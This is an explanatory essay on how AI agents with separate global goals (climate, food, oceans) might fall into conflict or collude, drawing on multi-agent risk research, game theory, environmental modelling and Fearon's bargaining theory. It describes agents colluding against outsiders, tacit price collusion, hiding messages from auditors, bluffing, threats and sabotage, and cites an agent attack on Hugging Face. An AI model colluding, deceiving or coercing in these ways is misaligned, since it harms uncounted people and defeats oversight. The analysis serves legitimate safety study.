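# Conflict and collusion among AI systems with different global goals

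## What conflict and collusion between AI systems mean

AI systems that each pursue their own goal can produce results that people do not want, through either conflict or collusion. Systems are in conflict when they fail to cooperate even though cooperation would have benefited all of them, and they collude when they cooperate in a way that harms others. Most research deals with narrow tasks such as setting prices or fishing from a simulated lake. A larger case, still hypothetical, involves autonomous systems with global goals such as limiting climate change, securing the food supply or protecting the oceans.

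Suppose there are three such systems, named Climate, Food and Ocean. An international climate fund runs Climate, which tries to maximise the tonnes of carbon it keeps out of the atmosphere. A food agency runs Food, which tries to maximise the number of people with enough to eat. A conservation body runs Ocean, which tries to maximise the weight of living fish in the sea. Each system can spend money, control equipment such as tractors and ships, and negotiate with governments, companies and the other two systems.

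A fertile river plain comes up for lease. Climate bids for it in order to plant forest, because growing trees store carbon, and Food bids for it in order to grow wheat. A hectare under dense forest grows no wheat, so the two bid against each other, and the money they spend on the contest plants neither trees nor crops. (How far the goals compete for land in reality is a matter for environmental models. The example needs only one plain where they do.)

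Ocean then proposes closing the fisheries along a stretch of coast and moving the fishing communities inland, which would raise all three systems' measures. Fish stocks recover, which raises Ocean's measure. The boats stop burning diesel, and Climate can plant carbon-storing mangroves on the empty shore. Food turns the harbours into fish farms that feed more people than the boats did. The measures leave out the families' loss of their homes and work, and count the families only as people whom Food can supply from somewhere else.

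None of the three systems malfunctions in either story. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the main survey of the field, stresses that agents can each serve their own principals faithfully and still produce disastrous outcomes together. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) likewise warns that making each agent safe by itself does not deal with what happens when agents interact.

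### Agents, objectives and three kinds of failure

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. Most of today's agents run on a language model, which is an AI model trained on text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that an agent differs from a chatbot that answers once because it works in a loop. It plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and starts again. An agent's objective is the measure it tries to improve, such as tonnes of carbon or people fed. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, so the climate fund is Climate's principal. Reid and colleagues use words like "negotiate" and "collude" only to describe patterns of behaviour, without implying that an agent has intentions or understanding as a person does.

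Hammond and colleagues classify failures by how closely the agents' objectives match and whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objectives but still fail to work together. Objectives count as the same only if the agents rank every outcome identically, so two agents that each want the same plain for their own project have opposed objectives. Two copies of Ocean miscoordinate if they send their only patrol ships to the same reef and leave another unguarded.

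Hammond and colleagues produced a small example of miscoordination. They trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Although both models had the same aim, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs when paired in simulated traffic. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

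Conflict is failure to cooperate because the agents' objectives differ. The objectives must still overlap somewhat, since agents with completely opposed objectives have nothing to gain from cooperating. Climate's and Food's objectives overlap because a drought hurts both forests and wheat. Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others or that their principals did not want. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting each other, but they do not expect the same of conflict and collusion. Those problems come from the agents' objectives, which more capable agents may pursue with worse results.

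### A land dispute in numbers

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other parties' choices, makes these definitions more exact. In this example, Climate and Food each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to share the plain (bid for half) or grab it (bid for everything). A payoff is what an agent gets from an outcome, measured by its own objective. One point is a million tonnes of carbon for Climate and a million people fed for Food. The figures are invented.

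| | Food shares | Food grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Climate shares** | Climate 3, Food 3 | Climate 0, Food 5 |
| **Climate grabs** | Climate 5, Food 0 | Climate 1, Food 1 |

If both grab, each pays so much for half the land that it has little money left for planting, which is why each gets only 1. If Food shares, Climate gets 3 by sharing and 5 by grabbing. If Food grabs, Climate gets 0 by sharing and 1 by grabbing. Climate does better by grabbing in both cases, and the same is true for Food, so both grab and both get 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

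Moving from 1 and 1 to 3 and 3 would be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome that allows no such improvement lies on the Pareto frontier. Both agents prefer 3 to 1, so we can identify the improvement without weighing carbon against meals. This makes the concept useful for agents whose objectives share no common unit.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off this frontier when objectives partly overlap. Only the bottom right cell meets that definition. The cell where Climate takes the whole plain and Food gets nothing lies on the frontier, because any change would leave Climate worse off. The definition therefore counts wasteful outcomes as conflict, but not outcomes that are merely unfair.

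Climate and Food could agree to share, but in a single round each would still gain by breaking the agreement. This is one of several reasons why bargains fail. When rounds repeat, an agent that grabs once gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3), then loses 2 points in every later round in which the other agent grabs in return (1 instead of 3). Sharing then becomes the better choice for an agent that gives enough weight to later rounds.

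### Who is outside the table

The same numbers also fit a case in which Climate and Food are two shops' pricing agents, "share" means "keep the price high" and "grab" means "undercut the rival". The outcome with 3 points each is still a Pareto improvement for the two agents, but the extra points now come from customers, and a competition authority would much prefer the outcome with 1 point each. Readers can't distinguish welcome cooperation from collusion using the table alone, because it doesn't show who else is affected.

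Definitions differ in how they account for those outsiders. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines collusion as secret collaboration that subverts the rules or aims of a system's designer, at other people's expense. Secrecy is a poor requirement here, though it is common in human cartels, because Climate, Food and Ocean could publish their fisheries plan in full, with the approval of all three principals, and the coastal families would be no better off.

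*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) emphasizes harm as judged by outside parties, partly because it is unclear whether language models have coherent preferences against which to measure a gain. The paper's example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where the damage to Hugging Face was what mattered, regardless of the agents' own scores.

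Harm to outsiders is the better test of collusion between systems with global goals, but it is hard to apply. Closing a fishery may hurt this generation of fishers and help the next. Consent also matters, because the same closure would look like ordinary conservation policy if the communities had negotiated it and accepted compensation. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists this difficulty of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation, the "boundary problem", among the field's open challenges.

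The fisheries plan is also more stable than a price cartel. Each cartel member has an incentive to undercut the others, but Ocean, Climate and Food have no such incentive, because each one's measure rises if it does its part. Hammond and colleagues allow for this case, in which the agents have complementary interests and are "jointly *misaligned*". A harmful shared plan is one that every participating agent prefers by its own objective and that leaves people worse off.

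### Three routes to a harmful shared plan

Explicit agreement is the most familiar way for AI systems to collude. Ocean sends the other two a proposal, and they negotiate over harbours and mangroves until they agree on terms. Their messages leave a record that auditors can understand, unless the agents hide their meaning in innocent-looking text.

Tacit collusion needs no proposal. Each agent responds to the others' actions with its own, as in the repeated land game, until they settle into a pattern that suits them all. Ocean might stop funding patrols wherever Food keeps its boats out, and Food might learn to keep them out. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) simulated a market in which two language-model sellers that gave weight to future profits ended up with prices 22 percent above the competitive level. When the sellers had access to different data, the figure dropped to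 7 percent. Climate, Food and Ocean would hold very different information about the world, so they might also find tacit collusion hard. A worldwide plan for land and sea also has no single, simple signal comparable to the market's price.

The last route, correlated behaviour, requires no response to other agents. Separate agents make similar choices because they share a model, training or information. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measured how often pairs of language models gave the same answer across 12 topics. They agreed substantially more often than the human benchmark of 14 percent, even when the two models were different. If Climate, Food and Ocean all ran on one model that tended to undervalue small coastal communities, all three could arrive at the resettlement plan separately, and an investigator would find no conversation in which they agreed on it. Similar habits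 can produce conflict as easily, such as when two agents with the same bidding style go after the same plain.

The routes overlap in practice. Hammond and colleagues doubt that explicit and tacit collusion can still be told apart when agents' communication looks nothing like human speech. They also discuss how sharing a model could lead agents to cooperate deliberately. If Climate knows that Food runs on the same model, it may treat its own choice as evidence of Food's. The only likely outcomes are then the two in which both agents make the same choice, and Climate shares because it gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. Some decision theorists endorse this argument even for a game played once. Whether deployed agents would follow it is an empirical question.

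### What exists today and what can serve as evidence

AI agents now write software, trade financial assets, browse the web and answer customers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used products as of the end of 2025: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 systems for automating office work. Nearly all of them rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so the worry about correlated behaviour applies to products already in use. The project's website (AI Agent Index, 2025) puts browser agents at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of autonomy, where the user only approves or observes.

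These agents mostly work separately. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another deliberately, apart from coding tools that hand parts of a job to worker agents. No public evidence has emerged of an autonomous system with a worldwide mandate like those of Climate, Food and Ocean. The index alone cannot rule one out, because Staufer and colleagues excluded companies' internal systems and agents built for a single field, and a climate or food system might be either.

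Nobody can therefore observe the case directly, so the evidence has to come from other sources. Environmental models calculate how much land, water or fish the goals require, and whether there is enough to meet them all. These models don't include agents, so they can't show whether two systems would fight over a scarce resource or share it. Game theory derives what agents would do from their objectives, information and ability to make commitments, but its conclusions are only as good as its assumptions. The payoffs in the land table were chosen to produce a conflict, and those in a real dispute might be quite different.

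Laboratory experiments replace the assumed agents with real language models, whose choices sometimes depart from the theory. Experimenters can also change one thing at a time, as with the sellers' data, to learn what causes a behavior. Realistic experiments are difficult, however. Hammond and colleagues point out that experiments with many copies of an advanced model are expensive, and that it is hard to build a test environment close enough to the world for the results to transfer. An agent that overfishes a simulated lake under one set of instructions may behave differently with real ships and a budget.

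Incidents involving deployed systems prove that a given kind of behaviour can occur outside the laboratory, with real money and real victims. But there have been few of them, and their causes are hard to determine afterwards. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which introduced the survey by Hammond and colleagues in February 2025, noted that most of the dynamics in the survey had not yet emerged. The incidents since then involve agents with narrow tasks, such as setting a price or passing a test. They are relevant to Climate, Food and Ocean only to the extent that the same mechanism would work with a broader objective and far greater resources, which is an inference in every case.

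## Climate, food and ocean goals: what environmental models show

The river plain that Climate and Food both wanted is fictional, but environmental scientists have built models that estimate how often such conflicts would occur on the real Earth. The models calculate what happens to crops, prices, fish and temperatures when someone pursues one goal hard. They contain no AI systems, but their results can show what systems with one goal each would have to fight over or agree on.

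### Land: the price of carbon and the price of food

Modellers usually represent strict climate policy as a carbon tax, a charge on every tonne of greenhouse gas emitted. In *Risk of increased food insecurity under stringent global climate change mitigation policy*, Hasegawa, Fujimori and colleagues (2018) applied a uniform worldwide tax in eight economic models of farming. In all eight, the tax raised food prices in three ways.

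Farmers pay a tax on the greenhouse gases they emit. At $100 a tonne, a kilogram of beef whose production released 30 kilograms of greenhouse gas costs $3 more, while a kilogram of wheat that released half a kilogram costs 5 cents more. (These figures are illustrative, but prices in the models did tend to rise more for livestock products than for staple crops.) The tax also applies to carbon stored in land, so anyone who clears forest for a field pays for the lost carbon, and land that could earn money as forest costs more to rent for growing wheat. Energy companies also replace taxed fossil fuels with fuel made from crops, which increases the demand for farmland.

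Hasegawa and colleagues compared two futures with a baseline in which today's climate never changes. In the first, governments do nothing and the world is heading for 2.7°C of warming by 2100. With middling assumptions about population and income, this puts 24 million more people at risk of hunger by 2050 than in the baseline. In the second, the tax holds warming to 2°C, and the increase is 78 million. Average food supply falls by 45 kilocalories per person per day in the first future and by 110 in the second. Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, where hunger is already worst, account for about 28 million of the 78 million.

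The models' estimates of the effect vary widely, from 2 to 56 million for warming alone and from 0 to 170 million for warming plus the tax. Fujimori and colleagues later compared six models and estimated an increase of 160 million by 2050 from mitigation policies, as SciDev.Net reported in *Poorly designed climate mitigation plans could increase hunger*.

By the central estimates of Hasegawa and colleagues, Climate's strict policy would worsen Food's measure by about 54 million people in 2050, the difference between 78 million and 24 million. A Food system that looked further ahead might judge the policy differently, because much of the extra damage from 2.7°C of warming would come after 2050.

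The result also depends heavily on how the tax is designed. It applies equally to a Danish dairy and a Malian herder, and nobody compensates people who can no longer afford to eat. Hasegawa and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a case against climate policy. They suggest spending the tax revenue on food aid in poor countries and helping farmers there adopt more efficient methods. Developing countries produce 75 percent of the greenhouse gases from cattle, sheep and other ruminants but only half of the milk and beef, so they have plenty of room to cut emissions while raising output. According to European Scientist's *Balancing food security and climate change mitigation policies*, Keywan Riahi, an energy modeller who worked on the later comparison, told reporters that protecting the poor would cost relatively little if governments managed it properly.

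Between Climate and Food, this food aid would be a side payment, something of value that one agent gives another to win its consent. If the aid is as cheap as Riahi expects, some deals should leave both systems better off than a bidding war would.

### Sea: feeding plankton with iron

Climate and Ocean could disagree over adding iron to the sea. In some parts of the ocean, including the waters around Antarctica, microscopic plants have plenty of nitrate and phosphate but too little iron to use them. Spreading iron there from a ship can set off a bloom of these plants, which absorb carbon dioxide. Some of their remains sink and carry the carbon into deep water. But the plants also use up nitrate and phosphate that currents would otherwise have carried towards the tropics, where other plants depend on them. Oceanographers call this "nutrient robbing".

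Tagliabue, Twining and colleagues (2023), in *Ocean iron fertilization may amplify climate change pressures on marine animal biomass*, estimated both the carbon gain and the loss of sea life. They fed the output of a model of ocean chemistry and plankton into a second model, which simulates animals that eat plankton and one another. Their main experiment made the favorable assumption that iron could be kept above the plants' needs across the whole ocean from 2005 to 2100. It used a high-emissions scenario for greenhouse gases.

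By 2100 the fertilised ocean had absorbed an extra 45 billion tonnes of carbon. This lowered atmospheric carbon dioxide by about 10 parts per million, a little over 2 percent of today's level. Tagliabue and colleagues regard even this as an upper limit. Marine animal biomass rose by about 12 percent at first and stayed above the unfertilised case for 19 years, but then fell steeply below it. Over the whole period, fertilisation reduced animal biomass by about 5 percent, on top of the 15.5 percent lost to warming alone.

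Fertilisation made the decline worse in 92 percent of the coastal zones that states control. Most of the zones that gained were small ones around sub-Antarctic islands associated with wealthy European countries.

A system like Ocean would support the iron ships if it looked 15 years ahead but oppose them if it looked to 2100, even with the same measure. Whoever sets its time horizon therefore decides whether Ocean and Climate are opponents on this question.

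The effect of fertilisation also depends on warming. When Tagliabue and colleagues ran the plankton model with a stable climate, fertilisation increased total plant growth over a century, because the gains in iron-poor waters exceeded the losses elsewhere. In a warming ocean, the surface mixes less with the nutrient-rich water below, so the fertilised plankton use up a nutrient supply that is already shrinking, and total plant growth falls. The trade-off may therefore be milder if emissions fall quickly, but Tagliabue and colleagues did not test this, since they used a single high-emissions path. They also note that uncertainty about how plankton take up iron could change the carbon benefit by a factor of two, with little effect on the loss of animals.

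### Sea: closing waters to fishing

Closing some waters to fishing can increase the total catch, so it can serve both Ocean and Food, whose goals here seem to conflict. Fish breed undisturbed inside the closed area, and some of them or their young move out to where boats can catch them. Closures might also help Climate, because trawlers drag heavy nets along the seabed and stir up mud, and microbes can turn the carbon in that mud into carbon dioxide.

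In 2021 the marine ecologist Enric Sala and his colleagues published a method for planning such closures worldwide. At the time, only 2.7 percent of the ocean was highly protected. Their program divides the ocean into grid squares and estimates how much closing each square would add to biodiversity, to catches and to the carbon kept in the seabed. A planner gives each goal a weight, and the program ranks the squares by their weighted gains.

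An invented example shows why joint planning can help. Suppose there is only enough money to police one reserve. Closing square A would add 10 points of sea life and nothing to catches, closing square B would add 10 points of catches and no sea life, and closing square C would add 8 points of each. Ocean alone would pick A, and Food alone would pick B. If both goals have equal weight, the program picks C, which gives each 80 percent of its largest possible gain.

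Sala's team found that well-placed closures could benefit all three goals. A globally coordinated plan would be nearly twice as efficient as separate national plans. In *Reply to: A path forward for analysing the impacts of marine protected areas* (2022), the team explained that the best plan closes 24 percent of the ocean if biodiversity and food count equally. That figure assumes that boats shut out of the closed areas stop fishing. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Third critique of Sala et al. 2021 published by Nature* (2023), a strongly partisan account, objects that crews usually fish somewhere else.

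The carbon estimate has fared worse. Sala's team calculated that trawling releases between 0.58 and 1.47 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide into seawater every year, and many news outlets compared this with the emissions of all air travel. *Quantifying the carbon benefits of ending bottom trawling* (Hiddink, van de Velde and colleagues, 2023) argues that the number may be 100 to 1,000 times too high. Its main objection concerns the decay rate, *k*. After *t* years, an initial stock of carbon *C* shrinks to *C* × e^(−*kt*). About 63 percent of the carbon disappears in the first year if *k* is 1, but only about 1 percent does if *k* is 0.01.

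Freshly fallen plankton on the seabed decays at rates of 1 to 10. Most of the carbon in the mud below is material that microbes have not digested, and it typically decays at rates of 0.01 to 0.1. Sala's team applied rates between 0.3 and 17 to the whole stock of carbon. Hiddink and colleagues add that the model attributes all the decay to trawling, as if carbon in undisturbed mud did not decay. They cite a review of 49 field studies in which 61 percent found no significant effect of trawling on stored carbon, 29 percent found less carbon and 10 percent found more.

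Atwood, Sala and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to: Quantifying the carbon benefits of ending bottom trawling*, argue that the critique rests on incorrect assumptions and has too little quantitative support, and that trawling contributes meaningfully to carbon loss. The mixed field results better support Hiddink's side on the size of the effect, but they do not rule out a real loss in some places.

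The catch estimate has a similar weakness. Fish populations grow more slowly when they are crowded, and Sala's team made crowding depend on the total size of a population, wherever its members live. In the model, cod off Norway could slow the growth of cod off Massachusetts. Ovando, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Global effects of marine protected areas on food security are unknown*, replaced this with more realistic regional assumptions, and the potential food benefit fell by 62 percent. The map of priority areas also changed, and the share of United States waters that could be closed without reducing food production fell from 46 percent to 13 percent. Ovando and colleagues conclude that the answer depends too much on uncertain assumptions for anyone to know the global effect, and they don't claim that their own map is correct. Sala's team answered in *Reply to: Global effects of marine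 protected areas on food security are unknown* (2023) that every model has assumptions and that their main aim was a flexible planning method.

The method can be sound even if its input data were poor. But systems that rely on the same poor data could agree on a plan with little real benefit. Based on the original carbon figures, Climate would help Ocean pay for a ban on trawling. If Hiddink and colleagues are right, the ban would provide only a small fraction of the carbon benefit Climate expected.

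### Atmosphere: one thermostat and several hands

Solar geoengineering means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere so that less sunlight reaches the ground. It would cool the planet without removing any carbon, so the cooling itself would not raise Climate's measure. Ocean might want a lot of it, because warmer water tends to mean fewer fish, while Food might want less, because it could disturb the rains that crops need.

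Cutting emissions is expensive and everyone shares the benefit, so each country is tempted to let others do the work (the "free-rider" problem). In a 2015 article on voting rules for geoengineering, the economist Martin Weitzman described the opposite problem. Cooling the planet by adding particles to the atmosphere could be cheap enough for one country to do alone, and all the others would have to live with the result. The country that wants the most cooling, which Weitzman called the "free driver", keeps adding particles until it is satisfied.

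He proposed a vote in which cooling increases only with the consent of a supermajority. The right size for that majority depends on how harmful too much cooling is compared with too little. Suppose one degree too much hurts a country three times as badly as one degree too little. A small increase then brings one unit of benefit to each country that wants more cooling and three units of harm to each country that wants less. Total welfare rises only if more than three-quarters of the countries want the increase, so the threshold should be three-quarters.

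*Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering* (2019), by Daniel Heyen, Joshua Horton and Juan Moreno-Cruz, changes Weitzman's game by letting countries counteract cooling. A country that finds the world too cold might, for example, release a powerful warming gas. In the model, this ability prevents the free driver from setting the temperature alone, but it can lead to three different outcomes. Countries may work against each other in a costly "climate clash", agree not to intervene, or agree on an amount of cooling, depending on how far apart their preferred temperatures are.

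Ocean and Food can stand in for two such countries. Suppose Ocean wants 1.5°C of cooling and Food wants 0.5°C. Each one's loss is the squared gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets, plus the cost of its own intervention, which is 0.1 times the square of that intervention in degrees. All the figures are invented.

| | Net cooling | Ocean's loss | Food's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody intervenes** | 0°C | 2.25 | 0.25 |
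| **Only Ocean can intervene** | 1.36°C | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| **Both intervene without agreement** | 0.95°C | 3.30 | 2.25 |
| **They agree on 0.9°C, and Ocean pays** | 0.90°C | 0.44 | 0.16 |

If only Ocean can intervene, it stops just short of its own ideal and Food has to put up with the result. If Food can counteract it, each responds to the other until Ocean is producing about 5.5°C of cooling and Food about 4.5°C of warming. The net result is close to what both could accept, but counteracting each other takes so much effort that both would have been better off if neither had started. Both do better under the agreement than they would by counteracting each other or doing nothing. Ocean has a reason to agree only because Food can retaliate, since its loss from acting unopposed would have been just 0.20. If Food wanted no cooling at all, it would prefer a ban on all intervention to any amount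 of cooling, unless Ocean offered it something in return.

The players in both papers are countries that know what they want and can observe what the others do. Nobody has deployed solar geoengineering at a scale large enough to test either model, and counter-geoengineering is even more speculative. To deploy solar geoengineering, an AI system would need aircraft, airfields and governments that would allow the flights. The reasoning still applies to any group of actors that share one global temperature and have the means to change it.

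### Which goals conflict, and what all three measures leave out

In December 2024, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research for governments, published a "nexus" assessment of biodiversity, water, food, health and climate, drawing on 186 scenarios from 52 studies. In these scenarios, prioritizing food production improved nutrition but damaged biodiversity, water and the climate. Prioritizing climate could harm both food and biodiversity, because climate measures competed for land. The broadest gains came from combining several measures, such as restoring ecosystems, reducing pollution, changing how people farm and eat, and cutting emissions.

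Much of the conflict therefore comes from the methods chosen to reach a goal. Climate and Food conflict over forest planting and energy crops, and this is the best-supported conflict of the three because several independent models show the same direction of effect. They don't conflict in this way when Climate replaces coal plants with wind turbines, which take up little farmland. Climate and Ocean conflict over iron fertilisation, at least over a century of high emissions, but Ocean would benefit greatly from lower emissions because warming alone reduces marine life. Food and Ocean conflict wherever Food needs this year's catch. Closing overfished waters to fishing may eventually help both, but the worldwide balance is unknown because Sala's estimates are disputed.

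These model results give some reason to expect that real AI systems with climate, food and ocean goals would find things to agree on. They are weak evidence of what the systems would do, because the models cover only the policies that their modellers thought to include. A system looking for the cheapest way to cut carbon might find other policies, and might ignore the harmless methods if they cost more.

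The studies also mention harms to people that none of the three measures would count. Hasegawa and colleagues note that farming is the main source of income for many people in developing regions, and that climate policies aimed at high-emission farming could worsen rural poverty. Food's measure counts a herder who loses her cattle and receives food aid as fed. Hasegawa and colleagues also say that their analysis does not properly cover the quality and variety of diets. Tagliabue and colleagues ask who would be liable if iron fertilisation emptied another country's coastal waters. Ocean's measure counts all fish together, regardless of whose waters they are in.

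None of the three measures therefore includes income, a varied diet, a home, or the right to refuse a plan or be compensated for it. They also leave out how gains and losses are distributed, so a worldwide total can rise while a particular coast or village is ruined. The systems would have no reason to protect these things when bargaining with each other, so they could agree on a harmful plan.

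## Theory: why systems with different goals may fight

Climate and Food may both need the same land without fighting over it. Political scientists have long asked when such rivalries between states turn into wars, and much of the theory of conflict between AI systems builds on their answers. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why leaders go to war when they know the harm it does. Because fighting destroys things that both sides value, both would have done better to agree at the start to whatever settlement ends the war.

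### The deal that beats fighting

Suppose that Climate and Food dispute 100 units of land. Fighting here includes every costly way of contesting it, such as bidding wars, lawsuits, lobbying and sabotage of the other's machines, and the winner takes all 100 units. Both systems know that Climate would win with probability 0.6. The fight would use up money and equipment worth 10 units of land to Climate and 15 to Food. (All the figures in this dispute are invented.)

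Climate can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units from fighting, and Food can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. These values are the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal. They add up to 75, so a fight wastes 25 units that the two could have shared. Any deal that gives Climate between 50 and 75 units is better for both than fighting, and these deals make up the bargaining range. In Fearon's notation the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is side A's chance of winning, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize.

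Fearon's result requires three assumptions: there is one true probability of victory, the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like, and neither side prefers a gamble to receiving its average value for certain. An agent that values every unit of land equally meets the last condition, because a 60 percent chance of 100 units is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 60 units.

An agent with a pass-or-fail target may prefer fighting to any deal the other side would accept. Suppose Climate's principal asks for at least 80 units and gives no credit for less. A deal at 80 would leave Food with 20 units, and Food expects 25 from fighting, so it would refuse. Because of how the principal wrote the target, any deal Food would accept is worthless to Climate, while a fight offers Climate a 60 percent chance of success, so the two systems fight.

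The formula includes only the losses that the agents count. Fearon sets aside wars that leaders start because other people suffer the losses, but agents with narrow measures could easily be in those leaders' position. If most of the damage falls on villagers whom neither measure covers, the losses the agents count might shrink to 2 for Climate and 3 for Food. The range of possible deals would then narrow to between 58 and 63 units. The agents could still reach a deal, but a smaller misjudgement would be enough to prevent one.

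### Private information and bluffing

Fearon argues that wars happen when something stops the two sides from finding a deal in the range, or from keeping it. Private information can stop them from finding one. Suppose Food has found a legal argument that Climate doesn't know about, and puts its chance of winning at 0.7. Food now expects 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55 units from a fight and demands at least that much. Climate still demands at least 50. The demands add up to 105, so no division of the land satisfies both.

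The two estimates can't both be right, and rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so the two sides could avoid the fight by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they may not do so because each side has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew more about its own reformed army than Russia did. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without spoiling the plan.

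Two systems that agree on their odds of winning may still fight if one doesn't know the other's cost of fighting. Suppose Climate can make a single final offer and knows only that Food's cost is equally likely to be 5 or 35. Food would accept 35 units in the first case and 5 in the second. If Climate offers 35, it is sure to keep 65. If it offers 5, it has a 50 percent chance of keeping 95 and a 50 percent chance of a fight, from which it expects 50. The lower offer is worth 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 50 = 72.5 units on average, so Climate makes it despite the risk.

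Climate can't learn Food's costs by asking, because Food would claim the lower cost either way. To convince Climate, Food has to do something that would be too expensive if its costs were really high, such as filing a large lawsuit. Fearon points out that such signals often work because they create a real risk of war.

Systems with worldwide goals would also face each other in many disputes at once. Repeated dealings can make announcements more believable, since a system caught bluffing will be believed less later. But they can also make it worthwhile to fight hard over a small dispute. Climate might use more resources fighting over one plain than the plain is worth in order to look tough in its next thousand negotiations.

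Fearon doubts that secret strength explains every case of misplaced confidence. If it did, leaders who met unexpected resistance should have concluded that the enemy was stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear example of this in an international crisis. Differences in judgement may matter more than secrecy. Two AI systems could likewise analyse the same data and reach different conclusions.

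### Promises that stop paying

Deals can fail even when nobody has secrets. In a four-year version of the dispute, the winner of a fight holds all 100 units for every year that remains. Climate's chance of winning a fight is 0.6 in the first year and 0.9 after that, perhaps because it is about to receive a more capable model.

If Food fights now, it expects 40 units a year for four years but loses 15 units by fighting, which leaves 160 − 15 = 145. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 units in the first year. After that, fighting would be worth only 0.1 × 300 − 15 = 15 units to Food, so Climate would not have to leave it more than 15 units over the last three years. Food attacks because peace is worth at most 115 units to it, less than the 145 it expects from fighting now.

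Harder bargaining in the later years would not save the deal. By then Climate could get 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 from fighting, so it would leave Food at most 40 of the remaining 300, bringing Food's total to at most 140.

Both systems would do better under an agreement that gives Food 40 units every year than by fighting immediately. Food would get 160 units in total instead of 145, and Climate would get 240 instead of 230. But Climate would gain by breaking the agreement in the second year, and Food can foresee this. The agreement fails because Climate can't bind itself to keep it, which makes this a commitment problem. Food fights now to avoid the poor terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect Climate to attack.

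Fearon notes that the rising side can sometimes make such a deal possible by limiting its own growth. If Climate's chance rose only to 0.75, fighting would still be worth 60 units to Food in the later years. Climate could then prevent a fight by giving Food 85 units in the first year.

A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. If Climate's chance of winning is 0.75 when it strikes first and 0.45 when Food does, Climate needs at least 65 units to hold back and Food needs at least 40. Software that could disable a rival's servers in seconds might create an advantage of this size. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have caused many wars by themselves, but he thinks they make other problems worse by narrowing the range.

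Sometimes a deal changes each side's chances of winning a later fight. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. A deal between Climate and Food over a field of wheat would rarely have this effect, but one over electricity, computing power or money would, because the system that gained them would be stronger in the next dispute.

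These problems depend on what political scientists call anarchy, the absence of an authority that can enforce agreements. Climate and Food would sometimes have such an authority. If their principals signed a lease in a country with working courts, a judge could hold Climate to its terms in the second year. Commitment problems should be more serious on the high seas, across hostile borders, or between systems powerful enough to ignore a judgment.

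### Stakes that come in one piece

If a government will lease the 100 units only as a single block, one system gets everything and the other gets nothing, so no split between 50 and 75 is possible. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war in principle but doubts that it does in practice, because side payments, taking turns or drawing lots can usually create something in between. He notes that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

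A lottery that Climate wins with probability 0.6 is worth 60 units to Climate and 40 to Food. Each does better than it would by fighting, by exactly the cost it saves. But if Food loses the draw, it gets nothing, while a fight would still be worth 25 units to it, so it will respect the result only if something binds it. Powell (2006) argues that, for this reason, indivisible stakes are a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war.

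### Dividing the gain, and why threats pay

Two systems with full information and perfect enforcement would still have to choose Climate's share, somewhere between 50 and 75 units. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If Climate gets *x* units, it gains *x* − 50, and Food gains (100 − *x*) − 25 = 75 − *x*. The product (*x* − 50)(75 − *x*) is zero at both ends of the range and largest in the middle, at *x* = 62.5. Food then gets 37.5 units, and each system gains 12.5.

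Nash's rule works for agents whose objectives have no common unit. If Climate measured carbon in kilograms instead of tonnes, every deal's product would be a thousand times larger, so the same deal would still have the largest product.

The rule also gives each side a reason to make fighting worse for the other. For example, Climate might gain the power to cut off Food's fertiliser supply, which would raise Food's losses in a fight from 15 to 25. Food might then find a way to raise Climate's losses from 10 to 20.

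| | Value of fighting | Deals both prefer | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither has a threat** | Climate 50, Food 25 | Climate gets 50 to 75 | Climate 62.5, Food 37.5 |
| **Only Climate has a threat** | Climate 50, Food 15 | Climate gets 50 to 85 | Climate 67.5, Food 32.5 |
| **Both have threats** | Climate 40, Food 15 | Climate gets 40 to 85 | Climate 62.5, Food 37.5 |

Climate gains 5 units from a threat it never carries out, so it would give up as many as 5 units to be able to make that threat. Once Food has armed itself in response, the split is back where it started, and both systems have spent resources on weapons. The bargaining range is now wider, which should make a deal easier to find. But if the systems fail to find one, the fight wastes 45 units instead of 25.

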